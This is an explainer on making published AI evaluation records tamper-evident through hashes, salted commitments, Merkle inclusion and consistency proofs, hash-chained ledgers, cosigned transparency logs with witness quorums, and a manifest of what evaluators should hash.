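# Outside witnesses for published AI evaluation data: timestamps, public logs and archives

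## What can change in a published evaluation, and the tools for noticing

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, grades its responses and publishes a score, usually with a report. AI companies, universities and government institutes publish these scores, and customers, regulators and other researchers use them to compare models and judge their risks. Most of the material behind a score is stored on machines the evaluator controls, where the evaluator can replace a file or rewrite a web page at any time. A reader who returns a year later generally cannot tell whether that has happened.

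One remedy is an external witness, a party outside the publisher's control that holds a hash (a short value computed from a file), a date or a copy of the material. The idea did not start with AI. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies public logs for the certificates that identify websites, and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. These logs let a website's owner find out about a bad certificate, but they do not stop anyone from issuing one. Similarly, an external witness to an evaluation can make a changed score detectable but cannot stop the publisher from changing it.

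### The parts of an evaluation record

The evaluation record for a published result consists of the test items, the answer key, the settings, the transcripts of what the model did, the scores and the report.

Some evaluators publish their test items, and others keep them secret so that no developer can train a model on them. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), which tests language models on medical physics calculations, does both. Ten programs generate the questions. Anyone can run the practice questions, but generating the 1,200 questions of the actual test requires a 32-byte secret key. The companies that serve the models still received the prompts when the test ran, so even secret items are held by someone other than the evaluator. The answer key is code that computes each reference answer, and a grader accepts any result within a tolerance band, for instance 0.5% for the calibration of a treatment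 beam. Widening the band would raise scores without changing any question or transcript, so the record should include the grader as well as the answer key.

Settings can change a score just as much. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common file format for evaluation results and have gathered results for more than 22,000 models in it. They note that Meta's language model LLaMA 65B has two reported scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, and that different evaluation software caused the gap. In over 98% of the runs they collected, the platform that served the model is unreported or unknown, and an outside witness can't preserve a detail that was never recorded.

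Transcripts and item scores are usually stored in a log file. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, writes one for each task, with the model, the settings, and the input, output, target answer and score of every sample. By default it keeps the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that failed. UK AISI's documentation page *Log Files* explains how to edit a log after a run, for example when a reviewer finds a bug in the grader. The editing function records the old score, who changed it and why, then recomputes the averages. This record is useful if the editor is honest, but it is stored in the same file, and the page also explains how to load a log, alter it and write it back. In its guidance on opening other people's logs, UK AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it.

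The report with its headline table is the part of a published evaluation that most people read, and the easiest to rewrite. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for its GPT-6 Astra model to report that figures in it had changed after publication. The numbers in such a table have no link to the transcripts unless the publisher creates one. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, create one for hardware benchmarks, using a hash to link every quantity in the text, a table or a figure to the observation behind it.

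| Part of the record | Who usually holds it | Who can alter it after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The evaluator; the model's provider receives the prompts | The evaluator, or the maintainer of a public data set |
| Answer key and grader | The evaluator, sometimes in a public code repository | The evaluator |
| Settings | Whoever ran the test, in logs and configuration files | The same party |
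| Transcripts | Whoever ran the test; the provider may keep its own | Each holder, in its own copy |
| Item scores | Whoever ran the test | The same party |
| Report and headline table | The publisher; leaderboards and papers copy figures from it | The publisher, and each host for its own copy |

Who may hold copies of the prompts and transcripts depends on who ran the test, and the format of Batzner and colleagues has a field for recording this. A developer that tests its own model is both evaluator and provider, so every copy may be inside one company. When an outside evaluator runs the test, the provider may hold a second copy, but it also has an interest in the score.

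### Four questions a later reader may ask

*Did this exist by that date?* An evaluator may claim to have fixed its grading rules before it saw any answers. Dates inside the files can't prove this, because whoever creates a file can enter any date. The format of Batzner and colleagues has separate fields for when the evaluation was run and when the record was created, which is useful for analysis, but the file's creator fills in both. The date has to come from an outside source. A timestamp authority can sign a hash of the file together with the time it received the hash, or the evaluator can anchor the hash by placing it in a widely copied record such as the Bitcoin blockchain. Either method establishes the latest date the file could have been created, though the file may be much older.

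To tell whether a published evaluation has changed, a reader needs something fixed to compare it with. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on a memory system for language models, describes hashes and signatures as detecting changes relative to a trusted release. This qualification matters because a publisher that prints a hash next to the download link can replace both the file and the hash. The comparison works if an external witness has held the hash since publication, or if the reader saved it at the time.

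A publisher could serve one version of a page to a regulator and another to the public. Each reader would find that the file matches the hash beside it, and neither would see any change over time. Public logs have the same weakness, called a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log can get around their auditing by showing different clients inconsistent views, and conclude that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The outside witness that helps here is a log witness, which checks that entries have only been added to the log and then signs its current state, so that readers can compare what they received with what others signed.

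*Can the data still be obtained?* Nobody can turn a hash back into the file it came from, so if the transcripts are gone, a dated hash of them is of little use to someone who wants to re-grade the answers. Only a deposit helps, which is a copy of the data, open or sealed, held by an outside party.

Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, a library may keep a faithful copy of a report without knowing whether the publisher revised the report before the copy arrived.

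### Hashes, commitments, salts and signatures

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, which Nusrat uses, returns 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, but changing one character in the file gives an unrelated value.

Two properties make the value useful as evidence. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. If an evaluator has lodged the hash of an answer key and then wants to change the answer to item 17, it needs a changed key that still gives the old hash. For a 256-bit function, finding one by trial and error takes about 2^256 attempts. Collision resistance is a stronger property. It means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash, even when free to choose both. Finding such a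 pair by trial and error takes only about 2^128 attempts, because a match between any two of the files tried is enough.

Hashes of evaluation data should have the stronger property, collision resistance, because the party with a motive to cheat also writes the file. An evaluator able to produce collisions could prepare a strict answer key and a lenient one with the same hash, register that hash, wait for the results and reveal whichever key suited it. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 no longer prevent this, since researchers have published collisions for both.

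A commitment fixes hidden content now and lets its owner reveal it later. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of the spring as the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv* and only later revealed the Latin sentence it spelled. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) give the modern definition in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. An algorithm Commit(m; ρ) takes a message m and a random value ρ and returns a commitment. The commitment must be hiding, so that it leaks nothing about m, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open it to two different messages. Hooke's anagram binds loosely, since the same letters may spell another sentence. In the paper's example, an insurance company passes an audit with a private model, and its commitment to that model prevents it from quietly switching to another one afterwards.

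Nusrat applied the idea to test items by publishing a SHA-256 commitment to the list of item identifiers and the hashes of the items' parameters. The questions stay secret, but anyone who later receives the key can regenerate them and check that they match the commitment.

A plain hash is binding, but it may not hide the content. Suppose an evaluator publishes the hash of the answer to a single multiple-choice item. The SHA-256 hash of the letter "A" begins 559aead0 and that of "B" begins df7e70e5, so anyone can hash the four possible letters and see which one matches. The evaluator can prevent this by hashing the content together with a salt, which is random data kept secret until the reveal. The published value becomes H(ρ || m), where H is the hash function, ρ is the salt, m is the content and || joins two strings. With a random 32-byte salt, anyone guessing the answer would have to guess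 the salt too. At the reveal, the evaluator hands over the salt and the content, and the reader recomputes the hash.

A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer uses a private key to sign a particular message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. If an institute signs the hash of its report, a reader who downloads the report from a mirror site can confirm that it is a version the institute signed. But the institute can sign a different version tomorrow, with any date in the text. A signature also doesn't show that the work behind the message was done correctly. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a prototype for signed receipts in AI audits, says that a signature in its design proves that a trusted key signed a statement, but not that the model or the code ran correctly.

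### A Merkle tree over four entries

To check a single hash of the whole evaluation record, a reader needs every byte, including test items the evaluator wants to keep secret. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the parts separately and combining the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains.

Take four entries: the test items with their key (d0), the settings (d1), the transcripts (d2) and the scores (d3). With the rules of Laurie and colleagues, the tree looks like this:

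```
L0 = H(0x00 || d0)      L1 = H(0x00 || d1)
L2 = H(0x00 || d2)      L3 = H(0x00 || d3)

N01 = H(0x01 || L0 || L1)
N23 = H(0x01 || L2 || L3)

root = H(0x01 || N01 || N23)
```

The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from inner nodes. Without them, N01 would be the hash of the string L0 || L1. Someone could then present L0 || L1 and L2 || L3 as the entries of a two-entry tree with the same root.

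Suppose the evaluator publishes the root and later gives an auditor the transcripts but keeps the items secret. The auditor already has the root and the number of entries, four. The evaluator sends d2, its position (2, counting from zero) and an inclusion proof, which here consists of two hashes, L3 and N01. The auditor checks the proof as follows.

1. Hash the transcripts with the entry prefix. This gives L2.
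2. Position 2 is even, so L2 is the left member of its pair. Compute H(0x01 || L2 || L3), which gives N23.
3. Halve the position to get 1. It is odd, so N23 is the right member of the next pair. Compute H(0x01 || N01 || N23).
4. Compare the result with the published root. If they are equal, these transcripts are the third entry of the tree.

If the evaluator had altered one word of the transcripts, step 1 would produce a different value, and so would every step after it. To pass the check anyway, the evaluator would have to find a collision in the hash function.

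The auditor has learned nothing about the items except a hash that covers them and the settings together. The scores are more exposed because L3 is the hash of the score file alone. If that file has few possible contents, the auditor could identify them by hashing each possibility and comparing the result with L3. Each entry that needs to stay hidden therefore needs its own salt.

Inclusion proofs stay short as trees grow. A proof for a tree of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, as *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes for device logs. For 1,200 test items, that is eleven hashes, or 352 bytes with SHA-256. Evaluators with private data stand to gain the most. In *MutMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, the hashes and summary figures are public, but the row-level records stay private because they contain text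 from other people's data sets, material from model providers or memory identifiers. Its benchmark manifests list 93,692 files. With a tree over those files, the author could show a sceptic any one of them, prove its inclusion with at most 17 hashes, and withhold the rest.

### Corrections, undisclosed edits and losses

When a file no longer matches its hash, at least one byte has changed. The mismatch looks the same whether the publisher fixed a typo, corrected a faulty answer key or raised a disappointing score.

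A correction is a change that the publisher marks and explains. Batzner and colleagues propose rules for corrections, though no dispute had yet arisen to test them. Their repository never edits an accepted record in place, because later analyses may depend on it. It adds a corrected record, keeps the old one, and links each to the other. A retracted record also stays, with a flag and a brief reason. Nusrat instead left the graded data unchanged. After the models had run, a reading of the professional report behind the radiation-shielding questions revealed two points that the questions misstated or left open. Nusrat kept the frozen grading and reported that, of the nine answers from the four best models that the grader had marked wrong, four had followed the report. Because the graded data did not change, every earlier hash of it should still match.

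An undisclosed edit is a change that the publisher neither marks nor explains, whatever the motive. Even a harmless correction counts if nobody mentions it. Some cases are borderline, such as a page marked "updated" with a new date but no description of what changed.

Part of a published record can be lost when links break, projects close, or people overwrite files by accident. Inspect can store logs in several places, including Hugging Face storage buckets. UK AISI cautions that the contents of these buckets are mutable, and suggests a unique path for each shared run so that a new log does not replace an old one. A reader who finds a mismatch in a replaced log may mistake the accident for a deliberate edit. A publisher can also claim that a file was lost to avoid showing it, and a hash can't be used to check whether that is true. If the key to a hidden test set is lost and no copy of the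 items survives, the commitment remains valid but nobody can ever open it.

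## What the publisher's own log can prove, and what log witnesses add

When a published file no longer matches its hash, usually only the publisher can explain why. Many publishers do so in a publication log, their own dated list of what they released and changed. It can range from a few lines on a web page to a signed tree of hashes. More elaborate logs make it harder to alter an old entry without leaving evidence. But the publisher still runs the log and holds any keys, so a reader with no earlier record of it has to accept the history the publisher presents.

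### Changelogs and git repositories

A changelog is a dated list of changes on the publisher's website. A reader can compare it with the current report and any copy saved earlier, but can't check much else. The publisher can delete or reword an entry, or add a backdated one. Forlini needed archived copies to find the altered figures in OpenAI's launch post, and a changelog on the same site would have been as easy to alter as the post.

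A changelog is still worth keeping because it can give the reason for a change. If an evaluator lowers a score from 71% to 64%, a pair of hashes shows only that the score file changed. The changelog can record that the grader had accepted empty answers, which items this affected and who noticed the problem. Anyone with the transcripts can then test the explanation.

Git, the version control system behind the hosting site GitHub, gives a reader more to check. Each commit (a saved state of the project) contains a hash covering all the files, the hash of the commit before it, a date and a message. Changing an old answer key therefore changes the hash of that commit and of every later one. A reader who wrote down a commit hash last year can check whether it is still in the history. If it is, the history up to that point is the same, unless someone has produced a hash collision. (Most repositories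 still use SHA-1, with an added check for the known collision attacks.)

The owner has several ways around this. Git takes its dates from the author's computer, where the author can set any date, so an evaluator could write a year of backdated pre-registration in one afternoon. The owner can also edit an old commit, let git recompute the later ones, and overwrite the public history with the result. People who already have a copy will see a notice when they next update it, but new visitors will see only the new version. Rolling back is even easier, since the owner only has to point the main branch at an older commit. The owner can also delete the repository. GitHub is an outside company, but it lets the owner do all of this.

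Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, rely on a repository of this kind. They tested three programs that scan AI model files for malicious code, in 510 runs on 170 files. One scanner, ModelAudit, flagged 60 of the 65 groups of harmless files, and reviewers counted these warnings as false positives, a rate of 92.3%. This rate depends on human judgement. The warnings concerned constructs that could be dangerous in another file, so a different counting rule would have produced a very different rate. Lan and colleagues therefore froze the file of reviewers' decisions together with the corpus manifest (a list of the parts of a record with their hashes), and put hashes of both in the benchmark's metadata. This protects against accidental changes, and a reader who copies the repository now can compare it with a later version. But the metadata is in the same benchmark bundle, so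 anyone who can change the decisions can also change their hash. The paper mentions no hash lodged with an outside party.

### Hash-chained ledgers

A hash-chained ledger links individual events. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the events and H is the hash function, the owner stores with event number i the value

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

which depends on that event and all the earlier ones. A reader recomputes the values from the start and compares them with the stored ones. If someone has altered event 5 and nothing else, the check fails at event 5. The last value fixes the whole ledger, so it is the only one a reader needs to keep.

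*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them on historical data. The data come in three periods, and the system allows only one test of a rule on the last period. A hash-chained ledger records every proposal, refusal, crash and result. It includes a failed rule whose Sharpe ratios (return relative to its variability) were 2.94 and 3.34 on the first two periods but only 0.26 on the last.

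Anyone promoting that rule would have a reason to remove the last result. Zhang reports that editing, removing or reordering an event makes the software halt the campaign. That stops an intruder or a careless colleague who changes one record and leaves the rest, but not the owner, because a plain hash chain contains no secret. The owner could remove the event, quickly recompute the later values, and publish a chain that passes the check. If the unwelcome result is the final entry, the owner doesn't need to recompute anything, because a ledger cut off just before it is still a valid chain. Zhang instead made the failure a centrepiece of the paper. But the public pre-registration and its ledger are in Zhang's own GitHub repository, and the paper mentions no outside timestamp or log, so a reader who verifies the ledger today learns only that its parts agree with each other.

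The same case shows what an internal record can add to an outside hash. The frozen specification was missing at the time of the final test because the system had written it to a temporary location. Zhang reconstructed it and checked it against the two earlier periods. The Sharpe ratio from the first period agreed to six decimals, and the hash of the data set matched. If a witness had held a hash of the lost file, a reader could test whether the reconstruction is identical to it. But the hash would not have shown why the file was missing or what Zhang did about it. The paper also lists the errors that the system's checks had missed and the change each one led to. For example, only one of 138 rules passed on one prediction market, and it had used trading volume from the period it was supposed to predict.

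### Signed Merkle logs

In a signed Merkle log, the owner puts the entries into a Merkle tree and signs the tree's size and root each time it grows. Log operators call the signed size and root a checkpoint. The owner can prove with a few hashes that an entry is in the log, as in the four-entry example above. The signature also gives readers evidence they can show to others. If a reader holds two checkpoints signed by the institute with the same size but different roots, the institute can't claim that the reader invented one of them, as it could with an unsigned chain.

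*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents such a log for records of what AI agents do. The software packs each run into a "capsule", signs it, and enters the seal in a Merkle log kept separately for each customer. In tests, verification rejected all three kinds of tampering tried. According to the paper, a reader can prove that someone removed or substituted a logged capsule, provided the reader has kept an earlier checkpoint. The guarantee doesn't cover runs that never entered the log. Whoever holds the signing key can also sign a capsule with false contents, and no later check will detect it.

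The owner of a log like this can still rebuild the tree from altered entries and sign a new root for readers who never saw the old one. The owner can also serve an old checkpoint to hide recent entries, write false dates into new entries, or switch off the server. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's design therefore includes a timestamp from an independent authority and cosignatures from independent witnesses. The papers by Zhang and by Lan and colleagues describe neither. However, NovaFabric is experimental software, and no independent verifier has yet tried the procedure outsiders would use to check an exported record.

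### Split views

A split view of a log can last for years without any reader noticing. Suppose an institute runs a signed Merkle log and finds that a model's failure rate on a safety test was 31%, not the 12% it had reported. It shows the regulator a log whose fifth entry is this correction, but shows customers a log whose fifth entry fixes a spelling mistake. Both versions have valid signatures and inclusion proofs, and each grows from week to week without losing an entry.

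Once the institute has split its log, it has to maintain both branches. It can't move a customer onto the regulator's branch, because no valid proof connects the customer's last checkpoint to that branch. A single comparison of checkpoints between the two groups would therefore expose the split, even years later. But readers of a log rarely know one another and have no routine for comparing checkpoints. Seyedkazemi Ardebili recounts that Certificate Transparency called for clients to exchange signed roots but left the mechanism to later work. Witness cosigning, proposed by Syta and colleagues, provides such a mechanism.

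The early design document (version 0) for Sigsum, an open-source project for logging signed hashes, assumes that an attacker controls both the signer's key and the log's key. If a software company uses someone else's log, an attacker would have to break into both organizations to get these keys, but a publisher that runs its own log already holds both. The designers consider their system secure if a monitor, someone who reads the log and looks for unwanted entries, can discover every signed hash that a user would accept. For evaluations, this means no customer should be able to receive a validly logged score that the public can't find.

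### A consistency proof from four entries to seven

A log witness can use a consistency proof of a few hashes to check quickly that a log has only grown, without downloading the whole log and rebuilding the tree.

Take the earlier tree, with the test items and key (d0), settings (d1), transcripts (d2) and scores (d3). Call its root R4. The evaluator then discovers a wrong answer in the key and adds three entries: the corrected key (d4), the new scores (d5) and a note giving the reason (d6). Under the rules of Laurie and colleagues, a tree of seven entries splits into a left part with four and a right part with three:

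```
R4   = H(0x01 || N01 || N23)         root of the old tree

L4   = H(0x00 || d4)
L5   = H(0x00 || d5)
L6   = H(0x00 || d6)
N45  = H(0x01 || L4 || L5)
N456 = H(0x01 || N45 || L6)          the three new entries

R7   = H(0x01 || R4 || N456)         root of the new tree
```

The old tree is now the left half of the new one. A witness that has stored R4 and receives R7 needs only one more hash, N456. It computes H(0x01 || R4 || N456) and compares the result with R7. If they match, the first four entries are the same as before.

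Suppose the evaluator replaces d3 with a file that has higher scores. The left half of the new tree then has a different hash, R4′, and the new root is H(0x01 || R4′ || N456). To satisfy a witness that has stored R4, the evaluator has to supply a value X for which H(0x01 || R4 || X) equals that root, which would be a collision in the hash function. The evaluator can't substitute R4′ for R4, because the witness takes the old root from its own storage.

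One hash is enough here because four is a power of two, so the old root appears unchanged inside the new tree. Going from three entries to seven takes four hashes: L2, L3, N01 and N456. The witness combines N01 and L2 to confirm the old root it has stored, then uses all four hashes to build the new one. A consistency proof for a tree of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. In August 2026, a public log run by Sigstore, a software-signing project, had passed entry number 76,716,892. A proof for a tree of that size needs at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

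### How a witness cosigns a log

A cosignature is a log witness's signature on the size and root of a log. The witness needs the log's name and public key before it can issue one. It also stores the size and root it last signed for that log, which are 4 and R4 in the example.

1. The publisher adds the three entries and signs a checkpoint with the log's name, the size 7 and the root R7.
2. The witness receives the checkpoint and a consistency proof from size 4 to size 7.
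3. It checks the publisher's signature, confirms that the log has not shrunk, and runs the calculation above with its own stored R4.
4. If everything matches, it saves 7 and R7 as its new state. Only then does it sign the checkpoint, adding the current time. A witness that signed first and crashed before saving could later sign a conflicting tree.
5. The publisher collects the cosignatures and distributes them with the file and its inclusion proof.
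6. The reader has a list of witnesses with their public keys, and a quorum, which is the number of cosignatures required. The reader checks that enough listed witnesses signed this size and root, then checks that the inclusion proof leads from the file to the root.

The last step does not require contacting the log, so a report downloaded with its proofs can still pass the check after the log has closed. Cosigning is also fast enough for evaluators. In Sigsum's early design, witnesses poll each log at least once a minute and refuse a checkpoint more than five minutes old. A publisher may have to wait five to ten minutes for a cosigned checkpoint.

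The limit on age guards against a publisher that conceals a correction by continuing to serve last month's checkpoint. The log is intact and the checkpoint's signatures are all still valid, but each cosignature includes a time, so a reader can see how old the checkpoint is and ask for a newer one.

Niels and Rasmus Dahlberg disagreed on Sigsum's mailing list about what a single cosignature proves. Replying to a November 2022 message from Dahlberg, Niels argued that two cosignatures from the same witness prove that every entry in the smaller tree is still in the larger one, but that a single cosignature proves nothing about the log because it may be the witness's first. Dahlberg held that a single cosignature also makes some claim about the log's state. Niels's more cautious reading seems right for evaluations. An institute could invent three years of history, with matching dates, and then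 ask for its first cosignature, which the witness would give because it has nothing to compare the log with. After that, the witness will refuse to cosign the log if an entry has been removed, so an evaluator benefits from being witnessed early, before there is anything to dispute.

### Quorums, and readers who trust different witnesses

An honest witness won't sign the log if the publisher has removed or changed any entries that were there when the witness last signed. Preventing the publisher from showing different versions of the log to different people, called a split view, takes several witnesses and a rule for how many must sign.

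Suppose there are n witnesses, and every reader requires cosignatures from at least k of them. To get two conflicting versions of its log accepted, a publisher needs at least k witnesses to cosign each version. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them must cosign both. An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions, so the publisher can't get both accepted if fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest.

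With n = 10 and k = 7, the groups share at least 14 − 10 = 4 witnesses. Three dishonest witnesses are too few for a split view, because the two versions would still need four honest signatures each, or eight in all, and only seven witnesses are honest. With four dishonest witnesses the attack works, because three of the six honest witnesses can sign each version.

Requiring seven of ten witnesses also allows for outages, since readers still accept new checkpoints when three witnesses are offline. Requiring nine would prevent a split view even with seven dishonest witnesses, but two outages would block every update. Requiring five gives no protection against a split view, because the publisher can show one version to five witnesses and a different one to the other five.

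"Dishonest" has to include any witness that signs two conflicting versions, even if the cause is a stolen key or a server restored from an old backup. It is also safer to count organisations than devices in the formula, since one bad decision or legal order might affect every device an organisation manages. For example, transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, which volunteers keep around the world but a single team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for. transparency.dev wants more independent organisations to run witnesses.

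The calculation also assumes that all readers choose from the same ten witnesses. Suppose a customer trusts one group of ten and a regulator trusts a separate group of ten, each with a quorum of seven. The publisher can show each group a different log, so the customer and the regulator can see different histories even if all twenty witnesses are honest and do their job correctly. Niels described the same problem for a user and a monitor who trust separate witnesses.

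Lists that only partly overlap protect less well against a split view than identical lists. If two lists of n witnesses have s members in common, there are 2n − s witnesses in total, and with a quorum of k the guaranteed overlap between quorums falls to 2k − (2n − s). For lists of ten with a quorum of seven, this is s − 6, so two readers who share nine witnesses have a guaranteed overlap of three, and two who share six have none. Regulators, journalists and customers who want this protection therefore need to agree on the same list, or nearly the same list. It would also be sensible for someone other than the evaluator to choose it.

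As a further safeguard, Niels suggested making the log's operator commit to a checkpoint before learning which witness is asking for it. A dishonest operator would then not know which version to show. This fits a design in which witnesses fetch checkpoints, but not the more recent witness interface, in which the log sends its checkpoint to each witness by name.

### Who reads the entries

A log witness doesn't look at the entries, so if an institute logs a score it made up, every witness will correctly confirm that the log has grown by one entry. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* divides verification into four parts: that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, that everyone sees the same log, and that the entries themselves are acceptable. Proofs and witnesses cover the first three, and the monitor checks the fourth.

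Monitoring a log requires understanding what its entries mean. For Go, a programming language with a public log of its software modules, anyone can check that no version of a module appears with two different hashes. The monitoring program downloads the whole log, keeps a local copy and polls for new entries. Similarly, a monitor for an evaluation log could raise an alert whenever the same model, test version and settings appear with two different scores and no correction entry links them. Checking whether either score is right would also require the transcripts and the grader.

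Monitors have to read every entry, including those that don't concern them. As transparency.dev explains, a log can't prove that it has returned every entry matching a search, so an operator could leave out inconvenient ones. Reading everything is easy in an institute's own log of a few hundred entries, but in a shared log with tens of millions, someone has to take it on as an ongoing job.

Even an honestly run log can end up with bad entries. A software bug put incorrect data into two entries in one part of Halloumi, a public log of website certificates run by IPng Networks. Entries in an append-only log can't be corrected, so IPng Networks retired that part in September 2025 and started a replacement. An evaluator in the same position would need to explain the new log convincingly, since a dishonest publisher could also claim a bug to get rid of an inconvenient history.

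### Public logs and witnesses in 2026

As of late 2026, the standards for logs and witnesses are more developed than the services. The Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP) publishes short specifications for checkpoints, cosignatures, the witness interface and the layout of log files, and several organisations use them. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness built to the C2SP interface, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a large public log that uses the C2SP file layout.

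The Witness Network maintains lists of logs, and witnesses that follow a list start serving new logs automatically. Geomys updates its lists every 15 minutes. According to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, its testing witness does so every three minutes and will be supported until December 2029. An evaluator with its own log could apply to join a list instead of negotiating with each witness. However, many of these witnesses are for trials. Geomys warns that its staging witness has a decent chance of running into bugs and that no one will be alerted if it goes down. TrustFabric had staging witnesses in April 2026, but its production witness was still in preparation, according to transparency.dev.

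With only these three organisations, the quorum formula gives a guaranteed overlap of one if readers require two of the three, so a single dishonest organisation is enough for a split view. If readers require all three, an outage at any of them blocks new checkpoints.

Most evaluators publish too rarely to justify running their own log, but they could use a shared one. Sigsum's design suits hashes of confidential data, because an entry contains only a hash, a signature, a hash of the signer's public key and a number that ties the entry to a time period. The publisher distributes the data by its usual means. To limit spam, the log checks that the publisher controls an internet domain. TrustFabric's first witness network covered Sigsum, Sigstore and the Go log.

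Sigstore's log, Rekor, is much busier. In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the general release of a redesigned version and said built-in witnessing would follow soon. Witnessing had been a goal since the alpha release, described in Sigstore's *Rekor v2*. Sigstore's *Releases* lists "Enable log witnessing" as a change in version 2.0.1, from November 2025, and NVIDIA's documentation lists witnessing as a feature of the redesigned log. Software support alone doesn't guarantee that a particular checkpoint has cosignatures from witnesses on the reader's list, which is what the reader needs. Sigstore also removed Rekor's search index and its built-in signed timestamps, so publishers get a date from a separate service. Sigstore advises publishers to save the inclusion proof they receive on upload, which will matter when the operator closes that year's log.

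The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a more general approach called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a June 2026 standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines it. An issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt, which anyone can verify offline. The issuer may encrypt the statement, so an evaluator could register a result before releasing it.

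The architecture lets each service choose how to protect its log, using trusted hardware, a consensus protocol or cryptographic evidence. If a service shows different people two different versions of its log, an auditor has to see both to detect the split. Birkholz and colleagues write that any auditor with read access can easily pinpoint an inconsistency, but this doesn't hold for an auditor who sees only one consistent version. An evaluator choosing a service should therefore ask which outside parties cosign its log or compare its checkpoints.

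The rest of SCITT is still in progress. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists the programming interface as awaiting publication in late November 2026. It also lists 39 related documents, many of them about AI agents and one about anchoring proofs of time in Bitcoin. Most are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, so their number is better evidence of interest than of adoption.

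### Use in AI evaluation

One of those drafts, from September 2026, applies SCITT to PRML, an open format for recording an evaluation's metric, pass mark, data set hash and random seed before it runs. The accompanying tool, falsify, is the clearest example of AI evaluation software that uses a public log. It hashes the criteria, obtains a signed timestamp and enters the hash in Rekor. If someone later lowers the pass mark from 0.85 to 0.80, the hashes differ and the tool reports tampering. Its developers state that a receipt doesn't show that the test ran afterwards or that the reported result is true.

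To check the log, the tool verifies the inclusion proof and the signed checkpoint. Its documentation doesn't mention a quorum of witnesses, so users apparently have to trust Sigstore not to keep two versions of the log. This is reasonable for most evaluators, because Sigstore has little stake in any particular AI score, while a publisher that runs its own log may have a large one.

Adoption is very limited. The developers' main example is a test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-generated text. They fixed and timestamped six pass marks on 11 October 2026, then reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them. UK AISI lists the tool's extension for Inspect, but that doesn't mean the institute uses it. A fundraising page, Manifund's *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, acknowledges that no tool of this sort is widely adopted in AI evaluation. In Manifund's *independent cryptographic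 review of prml*, PRML's author says that all four implementations are one person's work and asks for an outside security review. There is little public evidence that any government institute or large AI company enters its evaluation records in a cosigned log.

### Attacks and what detects them

The table compares an internal log with three kinds of outside evidence. The timestamp and deposit columns apply when the reader can get the timestamp or the deposited copy without the publisher's help.

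| What the publisher does | Internal log alone | Cosigned log | Outside timestamp | Outside deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an old entry or file | Detectable by a reader who kept an earlier root or copy | Witnesses refuse the altered log; an altered file fails its inclusion proof | The file no longer matches the dated hash | Comparison shows exactly what changed |
| Removes recent entries | Detectable by a reader who kept a later root | Witnesses refuse a smaller log | Proves the removed file existed, if it had a timestamp | The removed file survives, if the publisher deposited it |
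| Adds an entry with a false early date | Not detectable without an earlier root or copy | The entry is missing from earlier cosigned checkpoints | No timestamp supports the early date | No early date of receipt supports the claim |
| Shows readers different histories | Detectable if readers compare roots | Prevented if readers' quorums overlap in an honest witness | Not detected, since each version can have its own timestamp | Detectable if readers check the same deposit |
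| Keeps serving an old version | Detectable by a reader who has seen a newer one | The time in the cosignatures shows its age | A newer timestamp may reveal it | A newer deposit may reveal it |
| Never logs an unfavourable run | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Logs a false score | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Deposited transcripts allow someone to re-grade |
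| Deletes the data | Nothing to recover | Only hashes survive | Only the dated hash survives | The copy survives |

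## Preparing the record: what to hash and how

An outside witness usually receives only a hash, so how the evaluator prepares the record determines which disputes that hash can settle. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 500 items and publishes a page reporting 412 correct answers, or 82.4%. Some months later the page shows 413, or 82.6%, because the score for item 137 has changed from wrong to right.

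The report's hash would stop matching if the evaluator corrected the answer key, repaired the grader, ran the model again or just typed in a better score. To tell these changes apart, a reader needs a separate hash for each part of the evaluation record. The manifest lists these hashes.

### The manifest, field by field

Most fields below point to one or more files, and the manifest gives the hash of each file. Short facts, such as the model's name, can go in the manifest itself.

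| Field | What to include | Dispute that nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The exact content and order of all 500, each with an identifier | Whether the evaluator replaced a hard question with an easier one |
| Answer key | Accepted answers and tolerances | Whether the evaluator changed the key after seeing the model's answers |
| Prompts | The full text sent to the model, including instructions and examples | Whether the model received hints |
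| Test software version | Code commit, command, default settings, versions of other packages | Whether a rerun differs because of the software or the model |
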